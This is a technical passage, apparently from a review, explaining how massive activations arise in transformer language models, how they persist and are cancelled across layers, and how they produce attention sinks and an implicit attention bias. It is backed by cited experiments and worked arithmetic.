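As λ increased, the token became a dominant sink. Multiplying the whole output by λ, without subtracting μ first, had no such effect.

Li and colleagues conclude that high variance triggers the MLP. They mean that first tokens' attention outputs differ more from one text to another than later tokens' outputs do, because averaging over many tokens evens out the differences. But an MLP receives one vector at a time, so it can't respond to variance across texts. The experiment is easier to understand in terms of direction. Multiplying o by λ keeps its direction, while the formula above turns it towards o − μ, the part specific to this token and its context. Averaging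 removes that part at later positions but leaves it intact at the first.

### Long runs of one word

Repetition can produce a similar vector without any change to the mask. Yona and colleagues gave models a short opening followed by one word repeated hundreds or thousands of times. With more repetitions, the length of the later copies' vectors after the step-up layer grew close to that of the first token's. The copies also attracted about as much attention as a first token does in ordinary text.

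The reason is that an average of identical vectors is the same vector. In layer 1, every copy of "the" has the same value vector, because the rotation that encodes position applies only to queries and keys. A late copy still gives some weight to the opening, but that weight shrinks as the run grows. Suppose the opening has k tokens, the run has n copies, and no attention score is larger than B in magnitude. Each opening token then contributes at most e^B to the sum in the softmax, and each copy at least e^(−B), so

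total weight on the opening ≤ k e^(2B) / n

For any fixed opening, its share of the attention weight goes to zero as the number of copies, n, grows. With ten opening tokens, 1,000 copies and equal scores, the opening receives about 1% of the weight. The attention output of a late copy is then almost the same as if the word stood alone at the beginning of a text.

Yona and colleagues prove that the same holds for the whole model. As n grows, the final vector of the last copy converges to the final vector of a single copy with nothing before it. They also tested the first attention block of LLaMA-2 on repetitions of "cat", "dog", "the" and "bla". Within 500 repetitions, the block's output at the last copy came close to its output for the word alone.

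The hidden units involved are the ones that create massive activations at the first token.

| Model | Copies needed | Layer | Hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 450 | 3 | 7003 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 1,000 | 2 | 7890, 10411 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 4,000 | 2 | 198, 2427 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 1,200 | 2 | 7310, 8572 |

Setting these units to zero shortened the repeated tokens' vectors as well as the first token's, so one mechanism produces both.

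In LLaMA-2, however, 1,200 copies of "Another", "bit" or "dust" did not create new sinks. In the vocabulary test, nearly every entry was a spike token when placed first, and the theorem implies that late copies of a word should eventually resemble the first copy. For these words, 1,200 copies are probably too few. The bound above grows exponentially with the size of the attention scores, so a word would need a far longer run if its copies attend strongly to the start of the sequence.

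If the repeated word is also the first token, attention averages identical vectors at every position, so every position has exactly the same vector and the first token no longer stands out. Gu and colleagues found that the sink at the first token then disappears in LLaMA and Mistral models, as Peng and colleagues recount.

These results suggest that the models can detect the first token only indirectly, from an attention output that contains just the token's own value. In ordinary text, such an output reliably indicates the first position.

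### Full stops and newlines

Sun, Canziani and colleagues propose that a full stop in the middle of a text attends little to the many tokens before it. The embeddings of delimiters point in almost the same direction as the vector of learned gains in RMSNorm, so the gains lengthen delimiters' vectors more than other tokens' before they enter the early attention blocks.

A token with a long vector can attend mostly to itself. The query and key in its self-score both come from that vector, so doubling the vector's length quadruples the self-score but only doubles the token's scores with other tokens. If the self-score is positive, the softmax can then put most of the weight on the token itself, whatever comes before it. The attention block again reduces to nearly the fixed map M, which moves the delimiter's vector towards the trigger direction.

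In LLaMA-2-7B, the delimiter's massive activations seem to come from the same step as the first token's. In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined the chat version of the model on a text in which the first and 11th tokens were sinks. Both sinks emerged in the same layer and lasted equally long. The account of self-attention is less well supported, because Sun, Canziani and colleagues give no figures for how much attention weight delimiters place on themselves.

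Strong early attention to a full stop does not always make it a spike token either. Oh and colleagues found that attention gathers on full stops in the earliest layers of five models, before any sinks form. The first full stop then becomes a sink in LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, but in Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini only the first token does.

The account also fails to explain why only the first full stop or newline becomes a spike token in LLaMA-2-7B. All full stops have the same embedding, so they are equally aligned with the gains and should attend to themselves equally strongly. If a later full stop split its attention between itself and an earlier one, the result in layer 1 would be the same, because the two have identical value vectors, just like the copies in a long run of one word. By this reasoning, every full stop should become a spike token.

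A later delimiter's representation must therefore depend on whether another delimiter came before it. This must hold across different delimiters, since a newline can become the spike token in place of a full stop. The attention block of layer 2 may detect the earlier delimiter and move the later one's representation away from the trigger direction. Masking attention from a second full stop to the first could test this. If the second full stop then became a spike token, attention between delimiters would be the explanation.

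LLaMA-2-7B has a sink at a delimiter, but Llama-3.1-8B does not. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, suggest that this is because Llama 3.1 was trained on more computer code, where delimiters carry real meaning. Code made up at most 8% of LLaMA-2's training text (about 0.16 trillion tokens) and about 17% of Llama 3.1's (2.6 trillion tokens). But the amount of code cannot explain why the three sizes of LLaMA-2, which share a training recipe, differ in their spike tokens.

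Some models also create sinks much later, in a different way. In DeepSeek-14B, a reasoning model, Wong and colleagues found tokens far into the text that behaved normally until a middle layer, layer 22 by their count. That layer's MLP then gave them very long vectors in nearly the same direction as the first token's. Their inputs to the MLP were not very similar to the first token's, and several perpendicular input directions led to the same output, so more than one kind of input can trigger such an MLP. These tokens carried little meaning and had begun to separate from similar tokens about three layers earlier. Wong and colleagues found these later sinks in Qwen models and their derivatives, but not in LLaMA-2-7B.

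### Why training might favour these tokens

Isolation explains how a trained model picks out the first token. It does not explain why training should store large constant values there and not somewhere else. Sun, Chen and colleagues offer a conjecture with three parts:

- The first token is the only one that every later token can see, so values stored there are always available.
- Delimiters carry little meaning, so overwriting them costs little. Using a word rich in meaning would risk losing information.
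- The values appear only after a few layers because the model first needs time to pass the token's meaning on to other positions.

Sliding-window attention gives some support to the first part. Peng and colleagues note that in models that mix full and sliding-window attention, only the full-attention layers have a sink at the first token.

*Attention Needs to Focus* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) inserted a fixed token at a chosen position in every training text. When the fixed token was near the beginning, for example at position 2, it replaced the first token as the sink. When it was more than about 16 tokens from the start, the first token remained the sink. A fixed token near the start is visible to almost the whole text, and it is easy to recognise because it never changes. A token further in is not visible to the positions before it, so they still need a sink at the beginning. Visibility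 therefore matters, but a token can become the sink without being visible from every position.

The second part of the conjecture cannot apply to the first token, since the vocabulary test shows that meaningful words become spike tokens there as readily as words with little meaning. It fits the other spike tokens better, including the weak words in Mixtral and the late sinks in DeepSeek-14B. But these observations are only correlations. Delimiters are also frequent and have unusual embeddings, and either property could make them convenient as spike tokens regardless of their meaning.

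Because of the third part, later tokens in LLaMA-2-7B can get information from the first word at full strength only in the attention blocks of layers 1 and 2, before the massive activations dwarf the rest of that word's vector.

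## Why the values stay constant across layers and how they are removed

In LLaMA-2-7B, the massive activations that layer 2 writes stay almost the same size through layer 30 and then start to fall. Sun, Chen and colleagues showed this by plotting the three largest magnitudes after every layer, averaged over 100 sequences. In most of the middle layers, each of the three comes from the same token and dimension, so the same activations persist rather than being replaced by others of similar size. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call this pattern "rise-plateau-fall" and found it in all the Llama and Qwen models they examined.

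### Later blocks add too little to change the values

Because the residual stream is a running sum, the values last as long as later blocks add little to them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured the middle blocks' updates at a thousandth to a hundredth of the values' size. Adding 5 to a value of 2,500 changes it by 0.2%, while adding 5 to a typical value of 0.2 makes it 26 times as large. Layers 3 to 30 contain 56 blocks. If each added 5 with a random sign, the total drift would be about 37, or 1.5%. If all the updates had the same sign, the drift would be 280, or 11%, and with updates of 25, the upper end of the measured range, it could reach 1,400. So for the values to stay nearly constant, most updates must be near the lower end of the range or partly cancel each other.

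Two experiments support the idea that the middle layers inherit the values rather than produce them again. In one, Fahradyan and colleagues removed the residual connections, so that each block's output replaced the stream instead of being added to it. Massive activations still appeared in early layers but mostly stopped propagating to later ones.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, left the connections in place and removed one early MLP's contribution to the first token in Llama 3 8B. The first token's vector is normally at least a hundred times as long as other tokens' vectors. After the change, later layers did not restore this length, and the vector stayed within about twice the length of the others through the rest of the network.

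In some models, several layers write the values. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues had to remove the contributions of more than one layer in Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B to eliminate the effects of massive activations entirely. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that many layers write to the massive dimension in the models it examines. Shifting the value during training required rescaling the weights that write to that dimension in every layer, not just one. In such models, the plateau depends partly on layers continuing to write to the dimension. The super weights of OLMo-7B fit this pattern, since they write to one dimension from four different layers.

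### The middle blocks receive nearly the same input every time

Addition explains why the value changes little from one layer to the next. The middle blocks could still add different amounts for different words, but RMSNorm largely prevents this, so the plateau has nearly the same height in every text.

After RMSNorm, a spike token's vector is close to zero everywhere except at its massive activations. In LLaMA-2-7B, the first token and the first full stop each enter layer 3 as a vector with two clearly non-zero entries, one for each massive dimension. The ratio between these two entries is nearly the same at every spike token, so the normalized vectors are nearly the same. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the residual stream vectors of different spike tokens varied before the step-up MLP but had cosine similarities close to 1 after it.

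A middle MLP that receives the same vector returns the same output. This output differs between layers because each layer has its own weights, but within a layer it hardly depends on the word. The same is true of the attention block's output at the first token, which can attend only to itself. A full stop can also attend to ordinary words, but it attends mostly to spike tokens, whose value vectors barely vary.

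The large values persist because they make the normalised input constant, and the trained blocks respond to that input with only small updates. Training must have made these updates small, since the architecture does not require it and several MLPs in Qwen3-4B could write massive values themselves if their input pointed in the right direction.

Shi and colleagues measured the first token's vector in Qwen3-4B, using inputs from several tasks. After layer 7, its length stayed stable through the middle layers, and vectors from different inputs kept pointing in nearly the same direction. The learned gains of RMSNorm could rotate a vector, but here they mainly rescale the few entries that already dominate.

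### Late blocks subtract the values

Near the end of the network, one or a few blocks add values of about the same size as the massive activations but with the opposite sign, which mostly cancels them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues located these step-down blocks in seven models. The table converts their block numbers to whole layers. In Llama 3 8B, the step-up layer is the same layer where Oh and colleagues found the model's extreme hidden units.

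| Model | Layers | Step-up | Step-down | Full layers in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 32 | MLP of layer 2 | MLP of layer 31 | 28 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 40 | MLP of layer 4 | MLP of layer 39, attention of layer 40 | 34 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | MLP of layer 2 | MLP of layer 32 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | MLPs of layers 4 and 5 | MLP of layer 27, attention of layer 28 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | MLP of layer 5 | MLPs of layers 45, 46 and 47, attention of layer 48 | 39 |
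| Qwen3-8B | 36 | MLP of layer 7 | MLPs of layers 35 and 36 | 27 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | MLP of layer 7 | attention of layer 40 | 32 |

The plateau covers 75% to 91% of the layers. An MLP always creates the values, but an attention block can help remove them, and in Qwen3-14B an attention block removes them alone. At the first token, an attention block is a fixed linear map, so it can subtract a fixed amount as long as its input is constant.

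In LLaMA-2-7B, the MLP of layer 31 amplifies its input quadratically, as the MLP of layer 2 does. But the vector entering layer 31 already consists almost entirely of massive activations, and the MLP's weights turn it into an output of the opposite sign.

RMSNorm makes exact cancellation difficult because it removes nearly all information about how large the values are. After normalisation, a residual stream with 2,400 in dimension 2533 is almost identical to one with 2,700, so the MLP should subtract almost the same amount from both. The largest value in LLaMA-2-7B has a standard deviation of 141 across texts, so a remainder of around 100 would not be surprising.

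The first full stop is harder to explain because its two massive activations are only about a third as large as the first token's, but are in the same ratio to each other. If the MLP subtracted the same amount from both tokens, the full stop would end up with large values of the opposite sign. The published account doesn't explain how LLaMA-2-7B avoids this. The small entries that remain after normalisation may be enough to distinguish the two tokens.

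### What leftover values would do to the prediction

The model normalises each token's stream one last time before it computes the scores for the next token. If the first token still had a value of 2,600, this step would produce nearly the same vector for every possible first word, and the model would predict nearly the same continuation after "Summer" as after "The". Giving the massive dimensions zero weight in the final matrix would not solve the problem, because normalisation would still have shrunk all the other entries. The scores would be so close together that the softmax would spread the probability over much of the vocabulary.

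This damage would affect only the predictions made at spike tokens, since each prediction uses only the final vector of the token where it is made. A training text of 4,096 tokens may contain only two such predictions, but they count toward the loss every time, so training pushes the model slightly but constantly toward removing the values.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that similar vector lengths also make the final step more numerically stable. This is less convincing for models with a final RMSNorm, which rescales each token separately and so removes differences in length anyway.

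### When the values do not fall

Besides the cancellation, other tokens' vectors also grow in the last layers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran about 7,500 school mathematics problems through six models, including Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Bloom 1.7B. Over roughly the last 15% of the layers, the first token's vector shrank or stayed about the same length while other tokens' vectors grew sharply. The ratio of its length to theirs fell from more than 1,000 to less than 10. The other tokens' vectors had started to grow about halfway through the network.

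The first token's vector can therefore stop standing out while keeping some of its length. These measurements concern whole vectors, so they don't contradict the cancellation of individual values in the Llama and Qwen models. However, a falling ratio alone doesn't show that a model has a step-down layer.

*Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) describes a clearer exception to the usual late fall. Its baseline, an ordinary pre-norm transformer, developed massive activations after layer 7. They lasted through the later layers and then rose before the output.

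Yu and colleagues also report that the super activation in Llama-7B keeps exactly the same magnitude throughout the model. This may not be true in the last layers, since both LLaMA-2 models in the table remove their values there.

### Spikes and plateaus in hybrid models

In an ordinary transformer, every layer contains softmax attention, so it is hard to tell whether the values persist because later attention blocks use them. Hybrid models make this easier to study because only some of their layers use softmax attention, or "full attention". The others use linear attention, which stores earlier tokens in a matrix of fixed size and updates it at each token t:

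S_t = F_t S_(t−1) + k_tᵀ v_t

Here k_t and v_t are the token's key and value, and F_t controls how much of the old matrix remains. The model reads the matrix by multiplying it by the token's query. On long texts, this takes less computation than comparing every pair of tokens. The formula has no softmax, so it has no attention weights that must sum to 1.

Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, studied five types of linear attention in models with 24 layers and either 340 million or 1.3 billion parameters. Models of the same size had the same training recipe but different numbers of full-attention layers. In each text, they found the token that received the most attention and followed its largest value through the network.

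With two full-attention layers, the large values appeared as short spikes, rising just before a full-attention layer and dropping after it. Across 500 texts, the largest value in each run of linear layers before a full-attention layer was in the last layer of the run at least 99.4% of the time, compared with 9.1% for a layer chosen at random. Ordinary tokens often peaked in the same layer, but their peaks hardly stood out, while the sink token's value was typically several times its earlier maximum.

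To test whether full attention determines where the spike appears, the team trained 340-million-parameter models with a single full-attention layer at layer 4, 12 or 20. The spike moved with the full-attention layer, and was weak before layer 4, pronounced before layer 12 and largest before layer 20. This is the study's strongest evidence that the spikes are tied to full attention rather than to a particular depth.

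As the team increased the number of full-attention layers, the spikes merged into a plateau. The table shows how much of a spike remained in the linear layers between two spikes, as a percentage of the smaller spike, with the average magnitude in brackets. All values are for the 1.3-billion-parameter models.

| Linear attention | 2 full-attention layers | 4 full-attention layers | 8 full-attention layers |
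|---|---|---|---|
| RetNet | 19% (25) | 60% (103) | 85% (237) |
| HGRN | 7% (15) | 40% (133) | 93% (369) |
| GLA | 27% (38) | 52% (71) | 88% (361) |
| DeltaNet | 23% (42) | 45% (85) | 84% (406) |
| Gated DeltaNet | 18% (33) | 27% (34) | 78% (304) |

With eight evenly spaced full-attention layers, the percentage depends on one linear layer in each gap, compared with ten linear layers when there are only two full-attention layers. The high percentages therefore show that the values persist over a much shorter distance. But the magnitudes also rise about tenfold or more in most rows, so the team's definition of the percentage doesn't fully explain the plateau. In models with full attention in all 24 layers, the large values were stable through most of the network, as in LLaMA-2-7B.

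The team saw the same arrangement in 12 public models with up to 397 billion parameters, from the Qwen3.5, Kimi Linear, Nemotron-H and Zamba2 families. The sink token's largest value between spikes varied widely, averaging 413 in Nemotron-H-47B but only 14 in Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, far below the usual threshold of 100 for a massive activation.

### Delayed cancellation as an explanation of the plateau

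Su, Sun and colleagues explain both shapes by how many layers pass between writing a large value and cancelling it. In a Gated DeltaNet model with full attention at layer 12, they traced one spike by following a single dimension of a single token. Layer 11 wrote a very large value in that dimension. In layer 12, later tokens attended disproportionately to that token, making it a sink. The same layer then added a value of the opposite sign, which removed most of the spike.

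If the next full-attention layer is far away, the model cancels the value and writes a new one later. If it is close, the old value can still be there when the next layer needs it. The condition is simple arithmetic. Let a_0 be the size of the spike, P the total that later blocks add to it and C the total they subtract. At least a fraction θ of the spike remains as long as

C − P ≤ (1 − θ) a_0

For example, a spike of 1,000 stays at or above 800 if later blocks subtract a net total of no more than 200. A shorter gap contains fewer blocks that could subtract more than that.

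On this account, the plateau in an ordinary transformer is a series of spikes with no gaps between them, because every layer has full attention. The model can therefore write the value once and leave it in place until the last layers. The positions of the step-down blocks fit this account well. In six of the seven Llama and Qwen models, cancellation finishes in or after the last attention block. LLaMA-2-7B removes its values slightly earlier, with one attention block remaining.

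The evidence for delayed cancellation is weaker than the evidence for the spikes. The arithmetic shows when a value will persist, but it doesn't explain why training would favour keeping it. Most of the traces plot the largest dimension in each layer, so the dimension that forms a plateau could in principle change between layers. The team checked two models with eight full-attention layers and found that the largest dimension stayed the same from one layer to the next 74% of the time in the smaller model and 87% in the larger one. The leading dimensions are therefore fairly stable, though less so than in LLaMA-2-7B.

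The values in hybrid models also matter for performance. Su, Sun and colleagues set the first token's four largest values to zero before every full-attention layer in six Gated DeltaNet models. Average accuracy on ten tasks fell from 51.6% to 29.4%. Accuracy fell most on finding a specific item in a long text, from 36.9% to 4.3% on the hardest version, and only from 70.1% to 66.8% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Zeroing four random values had little effect in the two models where the team tried it.

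They also tried the opposite change, keeping the values high between spikes without retraining the models. Average accuracy on four tasks that require finding information in a text rose from 35.3% to 37.1%. In two models, most of the gain remained when they restored the selected values to normal before each full-attention layer. The gain therefore probably comes from the linear layers in between, which ordinary transformers don't have, so it isn't evidence that keeping the values high improves an ordinary model.

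## How massive activations act as a bias in attention

Attention in LLaMA-2-7B changes abruptly once the massive activations appear. Sun, Chen and colleagues gave the model a multiple-choice prompt and averaged the attention scores over all heads in each layer. They found that from layer 3 onwards, the tokens attend mostly to the two spike tokens. The massive activations also precede the sink in Qwen3-4B, where the MLP of layer 7 writes the massive values and, as Shi and colleagues found, the sink emerges in layer 8.

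Before a spike token reaches the attention heads, RMSNorm turns it into nearly the same vector in every text. This makes the token useful as a sink, and it makes the sink act something like a bias term.

### What RMSNorm leaves of a spike token

Take the average massive values in LLaMA-2-7B, 2,556.8 and −1,507.0, and suppose that the other 4,094 values in the first token's stream have a magnitude of 0.2. The root mean square is

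√( (2556.8² + 1507.0² + 4094 × 0.2²) / 4096 ) ≈ 46.4

Dividing by 46.4 gives about 55.1 and −32.5 in the two massive dimensions and about 0.004 in every other dimension. The two large entries account for 99.998% of the vector's squared length, so almost none of the vector is specific to the word.

The first full stop ends up as nearly the same vector, although its massive values are only about a third as large. They are 802 and −477, and dividing them by the vector's root mean square, 14.6, gives 55.0 and −32.7.

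RMSNorm also removes most of the variation between texts. The two massive values each vary by about 5.5%, as they would if they rise and fall together. Dividing by the root mean square cancels any change that scales both by the same factor.

For the same reason, the exact size of the massive values matters little. The table shows what RMSNorm would produce if both were smaller and all other values stayed at 0.2.

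| Massive values | After RMSNorm | Other entries after RMSNorm | Share of squared length in the two massive dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,556.8 and −1,507.0 | 55.1 and −32.5 | 0.004 | 99.998% |
| 255.7 and −150.7 | 55.1 and −32.5 | 0.04 | 99.8% |
| 25.6 and −15.1 | 50.6 and −29.8 | 0.40 | 84% |
| 2.6 and −1.5 | 12.5 and −7.3 | 0.97 | 5% |

Reducing the massive activations tenfold barely changes the vector that the attention heads receive, and the two entries still dominate it even after a hundredfold reduction. An intervention therefore has to remove nearly all of a massive activation to change that vector noticeably.

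The example leaves out the learned gains, which multiply each entry after the division. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that dimensions prone to very large values tend to have very small gains, for example 0.006 where the average is 1. A gain of 0.006 would turn 55.1 into 0.33. The thousands of small entries have a combined length of about 0.28, so they would no longer be negligible. The vector can therefore be treated as having only two entries only if the massive values are large enough to outweigh such small gains.

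An experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that the massive dimensions of Qwen3-4B do have small gains. In every layer after the jump, they took the first token's input to attention and zeroed the dimensions with the largest gains. The model's average accuracy on five tests was 64.4% with nothing zeroed, 64.9% with 10% of the dimensions zeroed, 64.6% with 70% zeroed and 37.9% with all of them zeroed. The 30% of dimensions with the smallest gains must therefore contain whatever the attention heads need from the first token. Zeroing the dimensions with the largest gains weakened the sink but did not eliminate it. Zeroing those with the largest activations instead, which would include the massive ones, substantially damaged the model.

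### Why some heads form a sink

In LLaMA-2-7B, a head's key matrix W_K has 4,096 rows of 128 numbers, one row for each dimension of the residual stream. A token's key is the sum of these rows, each weighted by the corresponding entry of the normalised vector. If a and b are the two massive dimensions, and the gains are absorbed into the rows, then for a spike token

key ≈ 55.1 × (row a of W_K) − 32.5 × (row b of W_K)

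The other 4,094 rows have weights of about 0.004 and contribute little. Everything on the right-hand side is a trained weight or nearly constant, so the head computes almost the same key for every spike token in every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that these keys typically occupy only one or two of the 128 dimensions.

A query q gives this key the score q·k / √128. Since k is fixed, only the query can change the score. It helps to split each query into the head's average query q̄ and a remainder δ that depends on the word and its context:

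q·k = q̄·k + δ·k

If q̄ points towards the spike key and the first term dominates, every token gives the spike token a high score regardless of the text. The head then has a sink if ordinary keys score lower. If q̄ doesn't point towards the spike key, the scores depend on the text, and so does the head's attention. All heads in a layer receive the same normalised vector, so this difference between them comes entirely from their query and key matrices.

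Sun, Canziani and colleagues illustrate this with t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional vectors as points on a plane. In a head with a sink, the spike keys lie closer to the queries of ordinary tokens than ordinary keys do. In a head without a sink, spike keys and ordinary keys are about equally far from those queries. The plots cover one head of each kind, and t-SNE distorts distances, so they are more an illustration than a test.

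Gu and colleagues measured the alignment more directly in Llama 3 8B. An attention score is the product of the query's length, the key's length and the cosine of the angle between them. The first token's key is much shorter than other keys, which by itself would bring its scores closer to zero. But its cosine with later tokens' queries is so much larger that those tokens still give it their highest scores.

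A spike token can attract attention despite its short key. In the models that Sun, Chen and colleagues examined, the scores between ordinary tokens are mostly negative after the massive activations appear, while spike tokens receive slightly positive ones. The short key therefore only has to produce a score a little above zero to exceed most of the others.

*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* identifies the coordinates responsible in layer 3 of LLaMA-2-7B as 58 and 122 of the 128, where queries and keys align. The standard Hugging Face implementation of LLaMA encodes position by rotating pairs of coordinates that are 64 apart, so it rotates these two together. Some pairs turn quickly as the distance between two tokens grows, but this one turns by only about 14 degrees per 1,000 tokens, so a key that relies on it can stay aligned with queries far along in the text. This would help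 explain how the first token remains a sink at long distances, though the paper does not make the connection.

Attention sinks can also depend heavily on a single coordinate in models that process other media as well as text. In *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), setting the largest coordinate of the sink tokens' keys to zero substantially reduced the attention that these tokens received across layers.

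Models can also give their queries a common component in different ways. GPT-2 adds a learned bias vector to every query, which makes q̄ large by design. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces that model's sink to the query bias, the first MLP's effect on the position encoding, and the structure of the key matrix. Disrupting any one of them weakened, removed or moved the sink. LLaMA-2-7B has no query bias and encodes position differently, so the geometry may be similar in the two models, but its origin is different.

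### How the softmax enlarges the difference

A modest gap in scores is enough to produce a strong sink. As an invented illustration, suppose that a spike token has a score of +1 and that 100 ordinary tokens each have a score of −5. The spike token's weight is

e¹ / (e¹ + 100 × e⁻⁵) = 2.72 / (2.72 + 0.67) ≈ 80%

Each ordinary token gets about 0.2%. Only the gap of 6 matters, since adding the same number to every score leaves the weights unchanged. For a gap Δ and n ordinary tokens, the spike token's weight is

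1 / (1 + n e^(−Δ))

With the same gap and 1,000 ordinary tokens, the weight falls to 29%. Keeping it at 80% would take a gap of about 8.3. This fits Gu and colleagues' observation that the sink ratio tends to fall as texts get longer, especially under a strict threshold.

The head can still attend to other tokens when they are relevant. If one of the 100 ordinary tokens has a score of +3 instead of −5, it receives about 86% of the attention weight and the spike token's share falls to 12%. The spike token is therefore a default that receives the attention when no other key matches the query well.

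### A nearly constant addition to the output

The value vectors follow the same arithmetic as the keys. For a spike token,

value ≈ 55.1 × (row a of W_V) − 32.5 × (row b of W_V)

LLaMA models rotate queries and keys but not values, so a head computes almost the same value vector for every spike token, regardless of the token's position in the text.

Sun, Chen and colleagues use this to split a head's output into two parts. Let C be the set of spike tokens, p_i the weight that token t gives to token i, and v_i the value vector of token i. Then

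output of token t = Σ_(i in C) p_i v_i + Σ_(i not in C) p_i v_i

The spike tokens have nearly the same value vector, v_spike, so the first sum is approximately P_t × v_spike, where P_t is token t's total attention weight on the spike tokens. The split of that weight between the first token and the full stop makes little difference to the sum.

The team plotted both parts for the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." in LLaMA-2-7B, where the spike tokens are "Summer" and the first full stop. The part from the spike tokens looked nearly identical for every token in the prompt. They repeated this with four other prompts in layers 3, 15 and 30, and within each layer this part was also very similar across prompts.

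A linear layer y = Wx + b adds the same bias b whatever the input. LLaMA-2-7B's attention blocks have no such parameter, but their heads still add a nearly fixed vector, which Sun, Chen and colleagues therefore call an implicit attention bias. Their evidence is a set of plots with no numerical measure of similarity, though the arithmetic of RMSNorm gives a good reason to expect the result. A later survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), treats the plots as strong evidence and cites training experiments with explicit bias parameters as causal support.

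The implicit bias has a nearly fixed direction, but it isn't a true constant because its size is proportional to P_t, which depends on the query. If one token gives 95% of its attention to spike tokens and another gives 90%, the bias is only about 5% smaller for the second token, but the weight left for all other tokens doubles from 5% to 10%.

The differences can be much larger. *Systematic Outliers* reports that the attention on such tokens ranges from 20% to 95% across heads and tokens. Over that range, the bias changes almost fivefold and the weight on ordinary tokens changes sixteenfold. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also found that the sink's strength varies with the prompt, but the layer where it appears does not. In Pythia 410M, the differences between two prompts were mostly in the middle layers. The massive activations supply a fixed direction, and the queries determine how much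 of it each token receives.

The bias may also be small compared with the rest of the output. Several groups have found that sink tokens have unusually short value vectors, and Qiu and colleagues conclude that sinks contribute much less to the attention output than other tokens do. If so, attending to a spike token may affect the output more by taking weight away from other tokens than by adding the fixed vector. The decomposition allows either effect to matter more, since a larger P_t always adds more of the fixed vector and leaves less weight for other tokens.

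### Setting the values to zero or to their means

To test whether the model needs the massive activations, Sun, Chen and colleagues changed them once, in the residual stream just after the layer where they first appear, and then ran the later layers as usual. In one version, they set the massive activations to zero. In the other, they set each one to its average over 100 texts, which removes any information carried by its exact size.

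| Model and intervention | Perplexity on WikiText | Perplexity on C4 | Perplexity on PG-19 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, original | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, set to mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA-2-13B, original | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA-2-13B, set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
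| LLaMA-2-13B, set to mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

Zeroing these few values leaves both models no measurably better than guessing, which would score about 40% on the five yes/no and multiple-choice tests averaged in the accuracy column. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values had no effect. The same pattern appeared in a CLIP vision transformer, where zeroing the two largest activations caused a significant drop in accuracy and setting them to their means did not.

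Replacing the values with their means works almost perfectly, so the model does not use their small differences between texts. This is expected, because RMSNorm removes such differences anyway. The experiment also confirms that no other part of the network depends on the exact values, not even the late blocks that cancel them.

The zeroing result is harder to interpret because zeroing changes two things at once. It removes the fixed vector, along with the spike key and the implicit bias, and it exposes whatever else is in the token's stream. In the worked example, the ordinary entries would rise from 0.004 to about 1 after RMSNorm, more than 200 times their usual size. Every later layer would then compute keys and values from content that RMSNorm normally scales down to almost nothing. The collapse therefore shows that a trained model depends on the massive activations, but not how much of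 the damage comes from losing the bias. However, some models survive zeroing.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues showed more directly that the sink depends on the massive activations in Llama 3 8B. When they prevented the first token's massive activations by removing one early MLP's contribution, the share of heads with a sink at that token, normally 85% to 100% in the affected layers, fell to zero and stayed there through the rest of the network. This dependence is a property of the trained weights and not of attention in general, because models trained with other kinds of normalisation can form sinks without massive activations.

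### Lowering the gating channel

Mao and colleagues tried a much narrower intervention in LLaMA-3.2-1B. For each of ten sentences, they replaced the first token's value in the model's gating channel (coordinate 894 of the input to the layer 2 MLP) with a chosen number and left everything else unchanged. They then measured the sink score in the layer 3 attention block, the first to receive the result.

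| Value of the gating channel | Sink score of the first token |
|---|---|
| 8.81 (unmodified average) | 0.89 |
| −2.5 and above, including zero | about 0.89 |
| −7.5 and below | about 0.46 |

The score changed in a sharp step. Its standard deviation across the sentences was below 0.03 at every setting. The massive activations were present when the team set the channel to 25 and absent when they set it to −25.

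Mao and colleagues conclude that the channel can be used to adjust the sink, but this works only when its value is pushed well below zero. Setting the value to zero removes the outlier that distinguishes the first token's input, yet the sink remains at full strength.

The gated MLP probably explains this. Hidden unit 1417 dominates the MLP's output, and its gate sum is w × c + r, where c is the gating channel's value, w is a positive weight and r is the contribution of the other 2,047 coordinates. If r is positive, the gate stays open when c is zero and closes only when c is negative enough to outweigh r. The step occurs between −2.5 and −7.5, which suggests that the other coordinates together contribute about as much as 2.5 to 7.5 units of the gating channel, a substantial amount compared with the channel's own value of 8.81.

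The massive activations at zero must be smaller than usual, because the hidden unit has lost much of its input. RMSNorm keeps this reduction from affecting the attention heads, so the sink score changes only when the activations have almost vanished. This also explains why the step is sharp.

The lower end of the range needs care as well. A sink score of 0.46 sounds as if the first token still attracts nearly half of the attention for some special reason, but on a short text even completely uniform attention gives a high score. The first token must give all of its attention to itself. Under uniform attention, the second token gives it a half, the third a third, and so on, so for a text of n tokens the score is

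(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / n

| Tokens in the text | Sink score with uniform attention |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.18 |
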